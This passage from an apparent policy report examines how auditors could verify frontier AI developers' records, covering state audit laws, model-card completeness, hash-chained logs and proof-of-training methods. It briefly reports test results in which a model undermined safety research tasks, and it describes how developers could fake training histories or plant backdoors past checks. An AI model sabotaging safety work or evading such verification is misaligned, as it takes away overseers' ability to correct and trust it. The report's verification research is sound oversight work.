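where *B* is the expected yearly benefit, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in that year and *H* is the harm it would do. Take a model with a benefit of $10 billion a year and a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the model passes comfortably.

If a filter costing $20 million a year halved the chance of the catastrophe, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, fifty times its cost. British safety law, with its test of gross disproportion, would require the filter. On the most natural reading of the bill, the model would be acceptable without it, which is a surprisingly lenient standard for a very profitable product.

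The answer also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. The model in this example fails if that chance exceeds 5%, and an honest verifier might struggle to tell whether it is 1% or 6%. Her best evidence is the full history of the tests, including the ones that went badly. The two discarded pathogen runs could easily change a verdict on adequacy, though they might not matter to a compliance auditor if the framework required only one test.

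### Hiring auditors before there are standards

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for the safety of frontier models. The only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one from NIST, the federal standards agency, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on several of the state measures, so it is sympathetic to them.

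California is trying to supply the missing standards. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. In Virginia, which is at an earlier stage, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

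All this concerns who may audit and how. A licensed auditor who follows every standard could still find that the company had deleted records she needed. The Californian working groups could help by telling auditors to withhold a favourable finding when important records are missing, as financial auditors do.

The White House has moved faster, but without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have four layers of control: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of these. The accord creates no new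 regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to check the controls against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

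It is also unsettled who will check the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this problem a giant loophole in the accord, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it. One advantage of the accord over the Illinois act is that its auditors could start work a year earlier, while the companies are still training their next models, and could ask the companies to start keeping particular records.

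### Whether the auditor comes too late

A right of access covers only records that still exist. By the time a yearly audit begins, the events that matter may be a year or two old, and the company has already decided what to keep, often without much thought. Records can disappear without anyone trying to hide them, because engineers delete failed checkpoints to save money and chat software erases messages on a schedule. Staff can write an account of the events afterwards, but it will be weaker evidence than records made at the time.

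The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like the big accounting firms, and it mentions Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But accountants have something to audit because federal law has, since 1977, required American public companies to keep books and records that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. Illinois requires AI audits but imposes no comparable duty to keep records.

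Supporters of the lighter approach reasonably reply that companies will keep good records because they need them. A company can't easily show that it followed its framework without evidence. The auditor has to assess its internal controls and describe what she reviewed. If she found no test logs from before September, she can write that, and the public will be able to read it unless the company can justify redacting it. The ban on false statements gives companies another reason to keep records. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which is much easier to prove with dated test results. The lighter approach also avoids a fixed list of records that would soon be out of date.

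The reply is convincing for records that make the company look good, but much less so for the others. If the company in the pathogen example keeps the two bad runs, an auditor may conclude that its system card was misleading. If it deletes them, the card is supported by one clean test and the team's sincere belief that the earlier questions were faulty, which looks a lot like good faith. The federal bill bans only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate, and missing records would make that knowledge harder to prove.

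A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that the Illinois audit covers. The federal bill's daily fines could reach $365 million in a year, which is a real deterrent to refusing an auditor access. But those fines wouldn't apply to material that the company no longer has, because it can't refuse access to it.

A short record-keeping clause would remove most of this problem. It could require a developer to log, from the start of training, every test for dangerous abilities and every decision to continue or release. It could also require the developer to keep these entries until five years after it withdraws the model, and fine it if any are missing. Storing the log would cost almost nothing. Lawmakers would also need to add the federal bill's record-keeping subsection to its list of violations that carry a fine, which may only mean correcting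 one letter.

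## How complete developers' documentation is, and what it costs

American law still leaves most record-keeping to companies' judgment. The second premise is that developers will record the important facts fully without too great a burden. Outsiders can rarely check this directly because the records are inside the company, so most researchers have measured what developers publish, and some have studied the people who write the documentation.

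### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a site where anyone can share a model, and *What's documented in AI?* covers the 74,970 models it hosted in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but they accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The study used a program to search each card for the standard sections.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
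| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

More than half of the hundred most popular models with cards had no evaluation section. Training sections were becoming more common, while most of the others were becoming rarer. The search also couldn't measure the quality of a section. Among the hundred most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", which may protect the developer but gives an auditor little information.

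The same paper includes an experiment on whether better cards increase downloads. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards it didn't change. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. Still, the experiment is weak evidence that good cards attract users, and it doesn't show whether they make models safer.

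Cards have since become more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found them for 67% of the models on the site, although half of the cards had 238 words or fewer. Cards in a smaller sample seem more complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 of 100 cards covered the model's architecture and how the developer measured its performance, but only about 60 described uses that the model was not meant for.

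*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the depth of the safety information in a model's card depends on who developed the model, and that the number of downloads does not predict it. Many of these open-weight models were trained partly on the output of other models, and their cards often don't name those models. An auditor may need to know which models they were, as the owl experiment showed.

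### The Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

Since 2023, a group of university researchers has scored AI companies on what they disclose about their most important models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of this index. Each edition has 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used in training, and gives one point for each adequate disclosure.

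| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 can't show how much more secretive the industry became, because the researchers had changed the test. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several of its model's abilities, and now has to list the ones it specifically trained for. The researchers also added three companies that disclose little, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Changes at individual companies are better evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

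Companies' scores also varied widely around the 2025 average. IBM scored 95. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, while the other ten companies averaged about 30. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

The scores are lowest where an auditor would most need information. Companies got 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 got none. They got 26% for computing power, and only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used in the final training run. The models that probably used the most were among the least documented.

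Disclosure about risk scored 32%. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on abilities help to sell a model, while results on risks may help somebody sue. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. The auditor who traced Heron's refusal rate had to check for this overlap before she could trust the figure.

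### System cards from the leading developers

Some leading developers now publish far more about their tests than they used to. Workroom Productions (2026), a software-testing consultancy, counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 200 pages and includes an analysis by a psychologist.

*Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare results between versions. According to the paper, the published results lack "binding", a reliable link to the system that customers are using. DeepSeek, for example, ran a succession of different systems under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, so a customer who looked up the safety results for that name could easily have read about a different model. Heron had the same problem, which another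 200 pages of test results wouldn't fix.

Bad news can also be hard to find in a long card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card reports British government tests in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula's researchers object that this result gets little emphasis and appears beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Outsiders also can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because those results depend on internal software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public can't use. Anthropic does disclose more than OpenAI and Google about test questions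 that leaked into training data, although it has stopped publishing some of those details.

Gallagher describes a similar case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In the introduction to its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards" for a model with high cybersecurity ability. On page 29, it acknowledges that these measures may not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks broken safety promises, so the selection of cases is not neutral, but anyone can check the two passages.

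Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods, and that the quality of this reporting has declined according to some analyses.

Most cards describe a model on its release day. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 evaluations reported by developers themselves, 87% of which were published when the model was released. Later results can take a long time to appear. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that only a few cards are updated over time to log failures and fixes. Most also leave out the parts of the system around the model, such as access controls and log retention.

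Some widely used systems have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for cards for 14 image and video generators and found none for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. Of the cards it found, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. As the paper notes, a company may have safeguards that it hasn't documented in public.

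Documentation varies widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. The other six got a D+ or lower. The grades are only a rough guide to documentation, since the information-sharing category also counts whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

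### What the reporting laws have changed

The clearest test so far is the European Union's requirement that developers publish a summary of training content, because researchers looked for the summaries both before and after enforcement began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) scored some early summaries in March, and their scores for describing public data sources ranged from 3.7% to 100%. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported at about the same time that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries that followed the official template.

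The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted 39 public summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, and published a preliminary assessment of them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most got a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. No developer had answered the template's question about which websites it collected data from. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of its many dated versions they had used. Others wrote that they "may use" a certain filter, so a reader can't tell whether they did.

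California's AB 2013, a separate law on training data, had a similar result. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures. OpenAI's was short and general, and Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

The effect of California's SB 53 is harder to isolate because the law is new and cards were already changing. In one discouraging case from the law's second month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but Google published none with the update. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the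 older model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which Gallagher takes as a sign that the updated mode had been running on the new model all along.

Laws can also lead companies to write a second, weaker document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it. Gallagher describes the framework as significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached to them.

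### Not recorded, or only not published

All of this concerns public documents. Google may well have tested the new Deep Think thoroughly and kept the results on file. An auditor with a right of access would then find them, but that right would not help her if no record was ever made.

Companies know much more than they publish. In 2024, when the Transparency Index first asked them to submit reports, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of this was simple clarification, for example that a company had employed no one to create training data, but some was figures for computing power and hardware that the companies had never released. In 2025, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their draft scores, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

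Some information probably doesn't exist. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model released before August 2025 may leave a gap in its training-data summary, provided it explains why, if it can't find a required fact despite its best efforts or could do so only at disproportionate cost.

The table gives a judgment, based on this evidence, about whether an auditor would find some commonly missing facts inside a company.

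| Missing from public documents | Would an auditor find it? |
|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Almost certainly; the company had to pay for it |
| Version of Common Crawl | Very likely; somebody downloaded particular files |
| Energy used in training | Perhaps only at the cloud company that ran the chips |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | Only if somebody measured it; she could measure it herself if the data still exist |
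| Why the team discarded a test | Often not, unless somebody wrote it down at the time |

Public documents therefore make internal records of numbers and files look worse than they are, but they may make records of reasons and decisions look better than they are, because readers can't tell from a polished system card whether anyone kept notes.

### Why people don't write things down

Winecoff and Bogen repeatedly found the same complaints about documentation in the studies they reviewed. Organisations rarely make documentation a priority unless a regulation or a client requires it. Engineers think it counts for less in evaluations and promotions than work on the product. The people who have to write the documents are often not the ones who benefit from them.

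Under time pressure, people copy text from another system's documentation, leave questions blank rather than look for the answer, and write down what is useful to themselves. If they put the work off, they forget things. The team in the pathogen example might honestly misremember in June why it had rejected its questions in March.

The intended reader is also often unclear. A technical report that suits a researcher may be useless to a customer or a compliance officer. Practitioners often only skim existing documents before arranging a meeting, and user-experience designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. That works inside a company, but the data scientists may have left by the time an auditor arrives two years later.

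Documentation doesn't always help people act on what they learn from it. In an experiment by Boyd that Winecoff and Bogen describe, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting. Those without it often saw the same problems once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to decide what to do about them.

Most of the studies rely on interviews, small laboratory exercises or public documents, and many predate today's largest models. They explain well why records have gaps but can't show how large the gaps are at a company such as OpenAI or Google. They suggest that more goodwill towards documentation wouldn't be enough to close the gaps, since many practitioners already agree that it is worthwhile.

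### Hours and money

The most direct measurement of the work involved comes from the experiment on Hugging Face, where each card took 40 minutes to write. At that rate, writing cards for all of the nearly 43,000 models that lacked one in 2022 would have taken one person about 29,000 hours, or roughly 15 years of work, which isn't much for that many models.

But 40 minutes is only the time needed to write a description. The writer hadn't built these models and could use only the information he or she could find. Developers would have to find facts that nobody has published, and get lawyers and managers to approve the text.

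At the same speed, the 3,000 words of the EU's documentation form would take about three hours and 20 minutes. If searching and checking made the whole job take fifty times as long, it would take about 167 hours and cost $25,000 at $150 an hour. IBM told the Transparency Index that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million in total, so the form would add 0.25%. For a frontier model, which costs far more to train, the share would be negligible.

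Companies had four weeks to answer the index's 100 questions in 2025 and could ask for two more. Only seven of the 23 companies approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 the year before, and one declined because its team was too busy. Because the deadline doesn't measure working hours, it shows only that a company can complete a report within about six weeks.

None of these figures covers the more ambitious proposal to keep records and revise a safety analysis throughout development. That would mainly take researchers' time, because they would have to stop and explain their decisions, and it might delay the release. A company racing its competitors might mind losing two weeks much more than spending $25,000.

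### Software that fills in the form

Practitioners often ask for as much automation as possible, and automated tools account for most of the environmental sections in Hugging Face model cards. Of the 639 cards with such a section, 542 contained text generated by AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. People wrote the section in at most 97 cards, or 0.3% of all the cards.

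This shows that software can fill in a section reliably, but not that the carbon figures were right. If the software measures the right thing, its measurements during training should at least be more accurate than someone's later recollection. The software could also sign each entry so that later changes can be detected.

Work that involves reading and judgment is harder to automate. For the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues had both an AI agent and their own team search public sources on six companies. For each company, the agent found extra information on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its answers. It added almost nothing on data, computing power and other facts about how a company made its model. The agent ran on Claude 4, and current models would surely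 do better, but they still could not find information that was never recorded.

Winecoff and Bogen point out that the reasons for design decisions are among the hardest things to automate and often the most important for judging harm. People have to update them by hand, so they are also the most likely to go out of date. An AI model could write a plausible reason for every decision in the log, which would be worse than a blank because an auditor might believe it.

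### Boilerplate and small developers

Critics expect documentation requirements to produce boilerplate, and the evidence largely supports them. Disclaimers fill the limitations sections of popular model cards, and many of the European summaries are vague. Scoring documents for completeness could make this worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes such a score for reports of AI tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a complete report as proof of a rigorous test.

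A law can reduce the problem by requiring statements that could turn out to be false, such as a checkpoint's fingerprint, the version of a dataset or the number of times a team ran a test. A developer's statement that its model "may generate harmful content" can't be shown to be false. Somebody also has to send incomplete forms back, because companies can otherwise leave even precise questions blank without consequences, as the unanswered question about websites shows.

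The worry about small developers is weaker. AI21 Labs, which is small compared with Google, raised its score on the index from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, even though the test had become harder. The company Writer also did well, and both finished far ahead of Google, Meta and OpenAI. Business customers probably helped AI21 Labs and Writer, since requests from clients are one of the few things that make companies write documentation. If companies of this size can produce it, lack of money isn't what stops the largest ones.

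Even a 3,000-word form would be out of proportion for a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend. Lawmakers can exempt small developers like this, as the American thresholds for revenue and computing power do, and their training tools can already record the basic facts with almost no extra work. The largest developers mostly write their own training software, so they would have to build the logging themselves. They would also have to give their staff time to write down the reasons for their decisions, and stop treating that work as less important than releasing the model.

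## How to tell whether a record is true and complete

The third premise is that someone other than the developer can show that the records are true and complete. A log could mislead an auditor even if the company gave its staff all the time they needed to keep it.

The log of the pathogen tests could mislead the auditor in several ways. Somebody might go back in June and change "usable help" to "no usable help". Somebody might have entered a wrong result in March. Or the log might contain only the clean third test, because nobody entered the other two. So the auditor has to establish that the log is unaltered, that its entries were true when written, and that it is complete. Reliable tools can detect alterations with little effort. Checking for false entries takes much more work, and omissions are the hardest to find.

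### Detecting changes to a log

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, the kind of fingerprint the auditor used to identify Heron's files. It also works for log entries. Changing one character of an entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another entry with the same hash.

Ojewale and colleagues link these codes in a chain. Their software computes each entry's code from the entry itself and the code of the entry before it:

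$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *e* is an entry, *h* is its code and *H* is the hash function. Suppose the pathogen tests are entries 41, 42 and 43, with codes 9c2f, 07ad and e611 (real codes are much longer). In June somebody edits entry 41 to hide the bad result, and its code becomes 5b30. Entry 42 still contains the old code, 9c2f, so a program that recomputes the chain finds a mismatch there. Deleting entry 41 would also break the chain.

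This check is weak if the company holds the only copy of the log. An employee who controls it can edit entry 41 and recompute every later code in seconds, and the new chain will pass the check. The employee could also cut off the end of the log, or write all of it in December with dates from March.

To prevent this, the company can regularly give the latest code to someone outside the company. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using timestamping or transparency services, and a regulator could also do this. The code doesn't reveal what the entries contain, so the company can share it without disclosing secrets. If the company submits a code every night and then rewrites its March entries in June, the new chain will contradict the code it submitted in March.

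Logs can also carry digital signatures. The writer signs an entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops an intruder from adding a forged entry unnoticed, but the company itself can still sign a false entry.

### A platform that writes the record itself

AIBoMGen, an open-source system from Ghent University, takes the signing out of the developer's hands. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a training platform that produces an "AI bill of materials", a signed inventory of what went into a model. The process has five steps:

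1. An engineer uploads the starting model, the dataset and the settings, but can't log in to the platform's machines or run other code on them.
2. One of the machines trains the model inside an isolated software container and records the settings, the software environment and the results.
3. After training, the machine computes a hash of every file that went in or came out.
4. It puts the hashes in a record of the job and signs the record with the platform's private key. It then writes the bill of materials, which refers to that record, and signs it too.
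5. Anyone with the public key can check the signatures, recompute the hash of a file and compare it with the one in the record.

If the engineer later swaps the dataset for a more respectable one, its hash won't match the recorded one. In tests, the platform reliably detected such unauthorised changes. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, producing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was about 3% of the total time for a 13-second job and less than 0.2% for a job of almost four minutes.

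Those were small models, and hashing takes longer for larger files. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) hashed the full training state of a model with 1.6 billion parameters after every step. Hashing took about six seconds per step and reduced training speed by 22%. They expect to eliminate nearly all of the delay by computing the hashes on the AI chips. A developer that hashed only its saved checkpoints would also lose much less time.

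An auditor can trust AIBoMGen's record more than most because the engineer doesn't write it. In exchange, the engineer can run only approved kinds of training, currently some simple classification and prediction tasks. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the platform a proof of concept that isn't meant for production. A frontier developer couldn't work this way because it changes its training software constantly. It also usually controls the machines, so it would probably hold the signing key.

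Even a perfectly neutral platform would sign some misleading records. If someone has poisoned a dataset but its format is valid, AIBoMGen will train on it and correctly record its hash. The auditor then knows which file the engineer used, but not whether the description of the file is accurate.

### Repeating part of the training

To check whether an entry is true, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on whoever wrote it. Training is a computation, so in principle she can repeat it, but repeating all of it is impractical as a routine check. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repeat only a small part of the training.

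*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced the basic method. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two are close enough, she accepts that part of the record. The method was originally meant to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves and hadn't stolen it.

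A chip rounds after every addition, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two correct runs of the same training end with slightly different parameters. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that an attacker could pass the check with a false history, and concluded that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

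Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data, and proposed two further checks. One uses the fact that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If the log lists certain documents as used between the eighth and ninth checkpoints, the ninth should predict them noticeably better than the eighth. The auditor can test this with only 1% of the documents.

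The other check makes it hard to invent a training history afterwards. The developer must derive the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset changes both, so a developer can't easily find a second dataset that fits the same series of checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested several kinds of cheating, mainly on a model with 124 million parameters. When they joined checkpoints from two different runs, the parameters changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they made up the intermediate checkpoints, those showed no memorization of the data supposedly just used to train them. The researchers could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

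Secretly adding data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of documents she doesn't know about. She can look for unusually large changes between checkpoints and repeat those parts of the training, but she would probably miss a modest amount of data added in only a few places. This gap is serious because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces them, so nobody can fix their order in advance.

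Two papers from September 2026 go further. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the need for any tolerance. Their software performs every addition in a fixed order, so an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor and an Apple laptop all produce exactly the same parameters, and any difference means that the record is wrong. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps of the 80,957-step training run. It wants volunteers to repeat individual steps on their own computers until they have covered the whole run. However, the arithmetic library is proprietary, which fits poorly with the project's aim of replacing trust with evidence.

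Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have a program check the training while it happens. For every update to the model, the program records fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after, and signs them into a chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates. In experiments, it detected almost every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model. But the program runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge, extract or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for academics who want to prove an honest result, but it is harder to justify for a company with hundreds of good engineers and billions of dollars at stake.

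All these checks require somebody to handle the developer's data and parameters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to keep them secret from the auditor, who holds only hashes of the data and the saved checkpoints. A computer cluster repeats the chosen part of the training with the originals and confirms that they match the hashes.

### Trusted hardware and mathematical proofs

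Some processors can run software in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip measures what it loads and signs the measurements with a key that is hard to extract.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip to attest training, fine-tuning and testing. The auditor gets a signed statement that a particular program used a dataset with a certain hash to produce a model with a certain hash, so she doesn't have to see the dataset or the model. Training software reads large datasets from an ordinary disk in random order, so PAL\*M measures each item as the software reads it and combines the results in a way that doesn't depend on the order. For Heron, a chip could have attested which checkpoint the company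 tested, so the auditor wouldn't have had to rely on a fingerprint that somebody had copied from one form to another.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) noted that Nvidia's protection for the H100 worked only with a single chip. This was a major limitation because large models need many chips working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the connections between chips.

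Physical access is a harder problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what their system is meant to resist. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had used an attack called TEE.Fail to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated servers, and had shown that such keys could also compromise Nvidia's protection. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* links the research to Daniel Genkin, an associate professor there. Trusted hardware mostly protects a customer from a cloud company's software and staff, but in an audit, the developer under suspicion may own the building and have access to the server room. The evidence would be stronger if the chips were in somebody else's data centre, or in enclosures that the developer couldn't open unnoticed.

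Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that it carried out a specified computation, and anyone can check the proof within seconds without seeing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a 30-day training run on the same machines would take about 80 years.

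The table compares the reported costs. The researchers used different models and equipment, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Reported extra cost | What the auditor still has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tests and fixed data order | 1.3% of the computing power used in training, plus any repeated training | Small additions of data |
| Random replay during training | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Whether the developer has broken into the checking program |
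| Exact repetition on any hardware | About five times the normal cost of training | Whether enough people repeat the steps |
| Trusted hardware | Under 11% for common operations | Tampering with the chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | About 1,000 times the original computation | Whether the developer also ran something else |

Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first of its kind that is practical at a billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger. For now, an auditor of a frontier developer would have to rely mostly on repeating selected tests and short stretches of training.

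Proofs about a finished model are closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list a company, Attestable, that reports proving the answers of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one chip. Such a proof could let a customer confirm that an answer came from the model the developer had committed to, so the developer could no longer swap Heron's files unnoticed.

### How many entries to check

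An auditor who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the log's entries are false. The chance that one randomly chosen entry is true is 1 − *f*. If she checks *n* entries, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that she finds at least one false entry is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of a log's entries are false and an auditor checks 300 at random, the chance that her sample includes at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the log's size as long as the log is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks are about as informative for a log of a million entries as for one of 20,000.

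Her chance of finding a false entry depends on how common they are. If only one in a thousand is false, she will find one in 300 checks just 26% of the time, and she would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. It also depends on whether she recognises a false entry when she sees it. If she recognises only half of the false entries she checks, the 95% falls to 78%.

The developer must not know in advance which entries the auditor will choose, or be able to change them once she has chosen. She should therefore get the log's latest hash first and then pick entries at random. If she lets the developer pick representative examples for her, the formula no longer applies.

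Random sampling is good at finding widespread sloppiness but bad at finding a single important lie. If one entry in a log of 40,000 is false, a random sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including it. Similarly, if a developer tampers with 300 training updates, replaying a random 1% of all updates has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 1% chance if the developer tampers with just one. An auditor should therefore check every test for dangerous abilities and every decision to release a model, and use random sampling for the thousands of routine entries.

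Sampling the log can't reveal what it leaves out. If the company never logged the two bad pathogen tests, every entry may still be true. In that case *f* is zero, and she won't find a false entry even if she checks them all. A hash chain doesn't help, because the software can only link entries that exist. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe a verified timeline as "complete relative to the stored log".

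To find omissions, an auditor has to start from something outside the log and look for the matching entry. Financial auditors do this when they take a delivery note and check that the sale is in the accounts. An AI auditor could start with records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, the checkpoints on the company's disks, or the invoices from the contractors who wrote the test questions. If a job called "bio-eval-2" ran on 12 March and the log has no test for that day, she has found a possible omission to ask about.

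### Accounting for the computing power

Computing power is especially useful for this, because a large training run is hard to hide. Chips are expensive, and somebody usually keeps count of them. Suppose a company declares one training run for the month, of a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run needed

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$$

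operations. The company used a cluster of 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and the auditor assumes that the chips achieved 40% of this. In that time, the cluster could have delivered

$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. The declared run accounts for 58% of that, which leaves 42% unexplained. The missing computing power would be enough to train a second model of the same size on about 7 trillion tokens.

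There are many innocent explanations:

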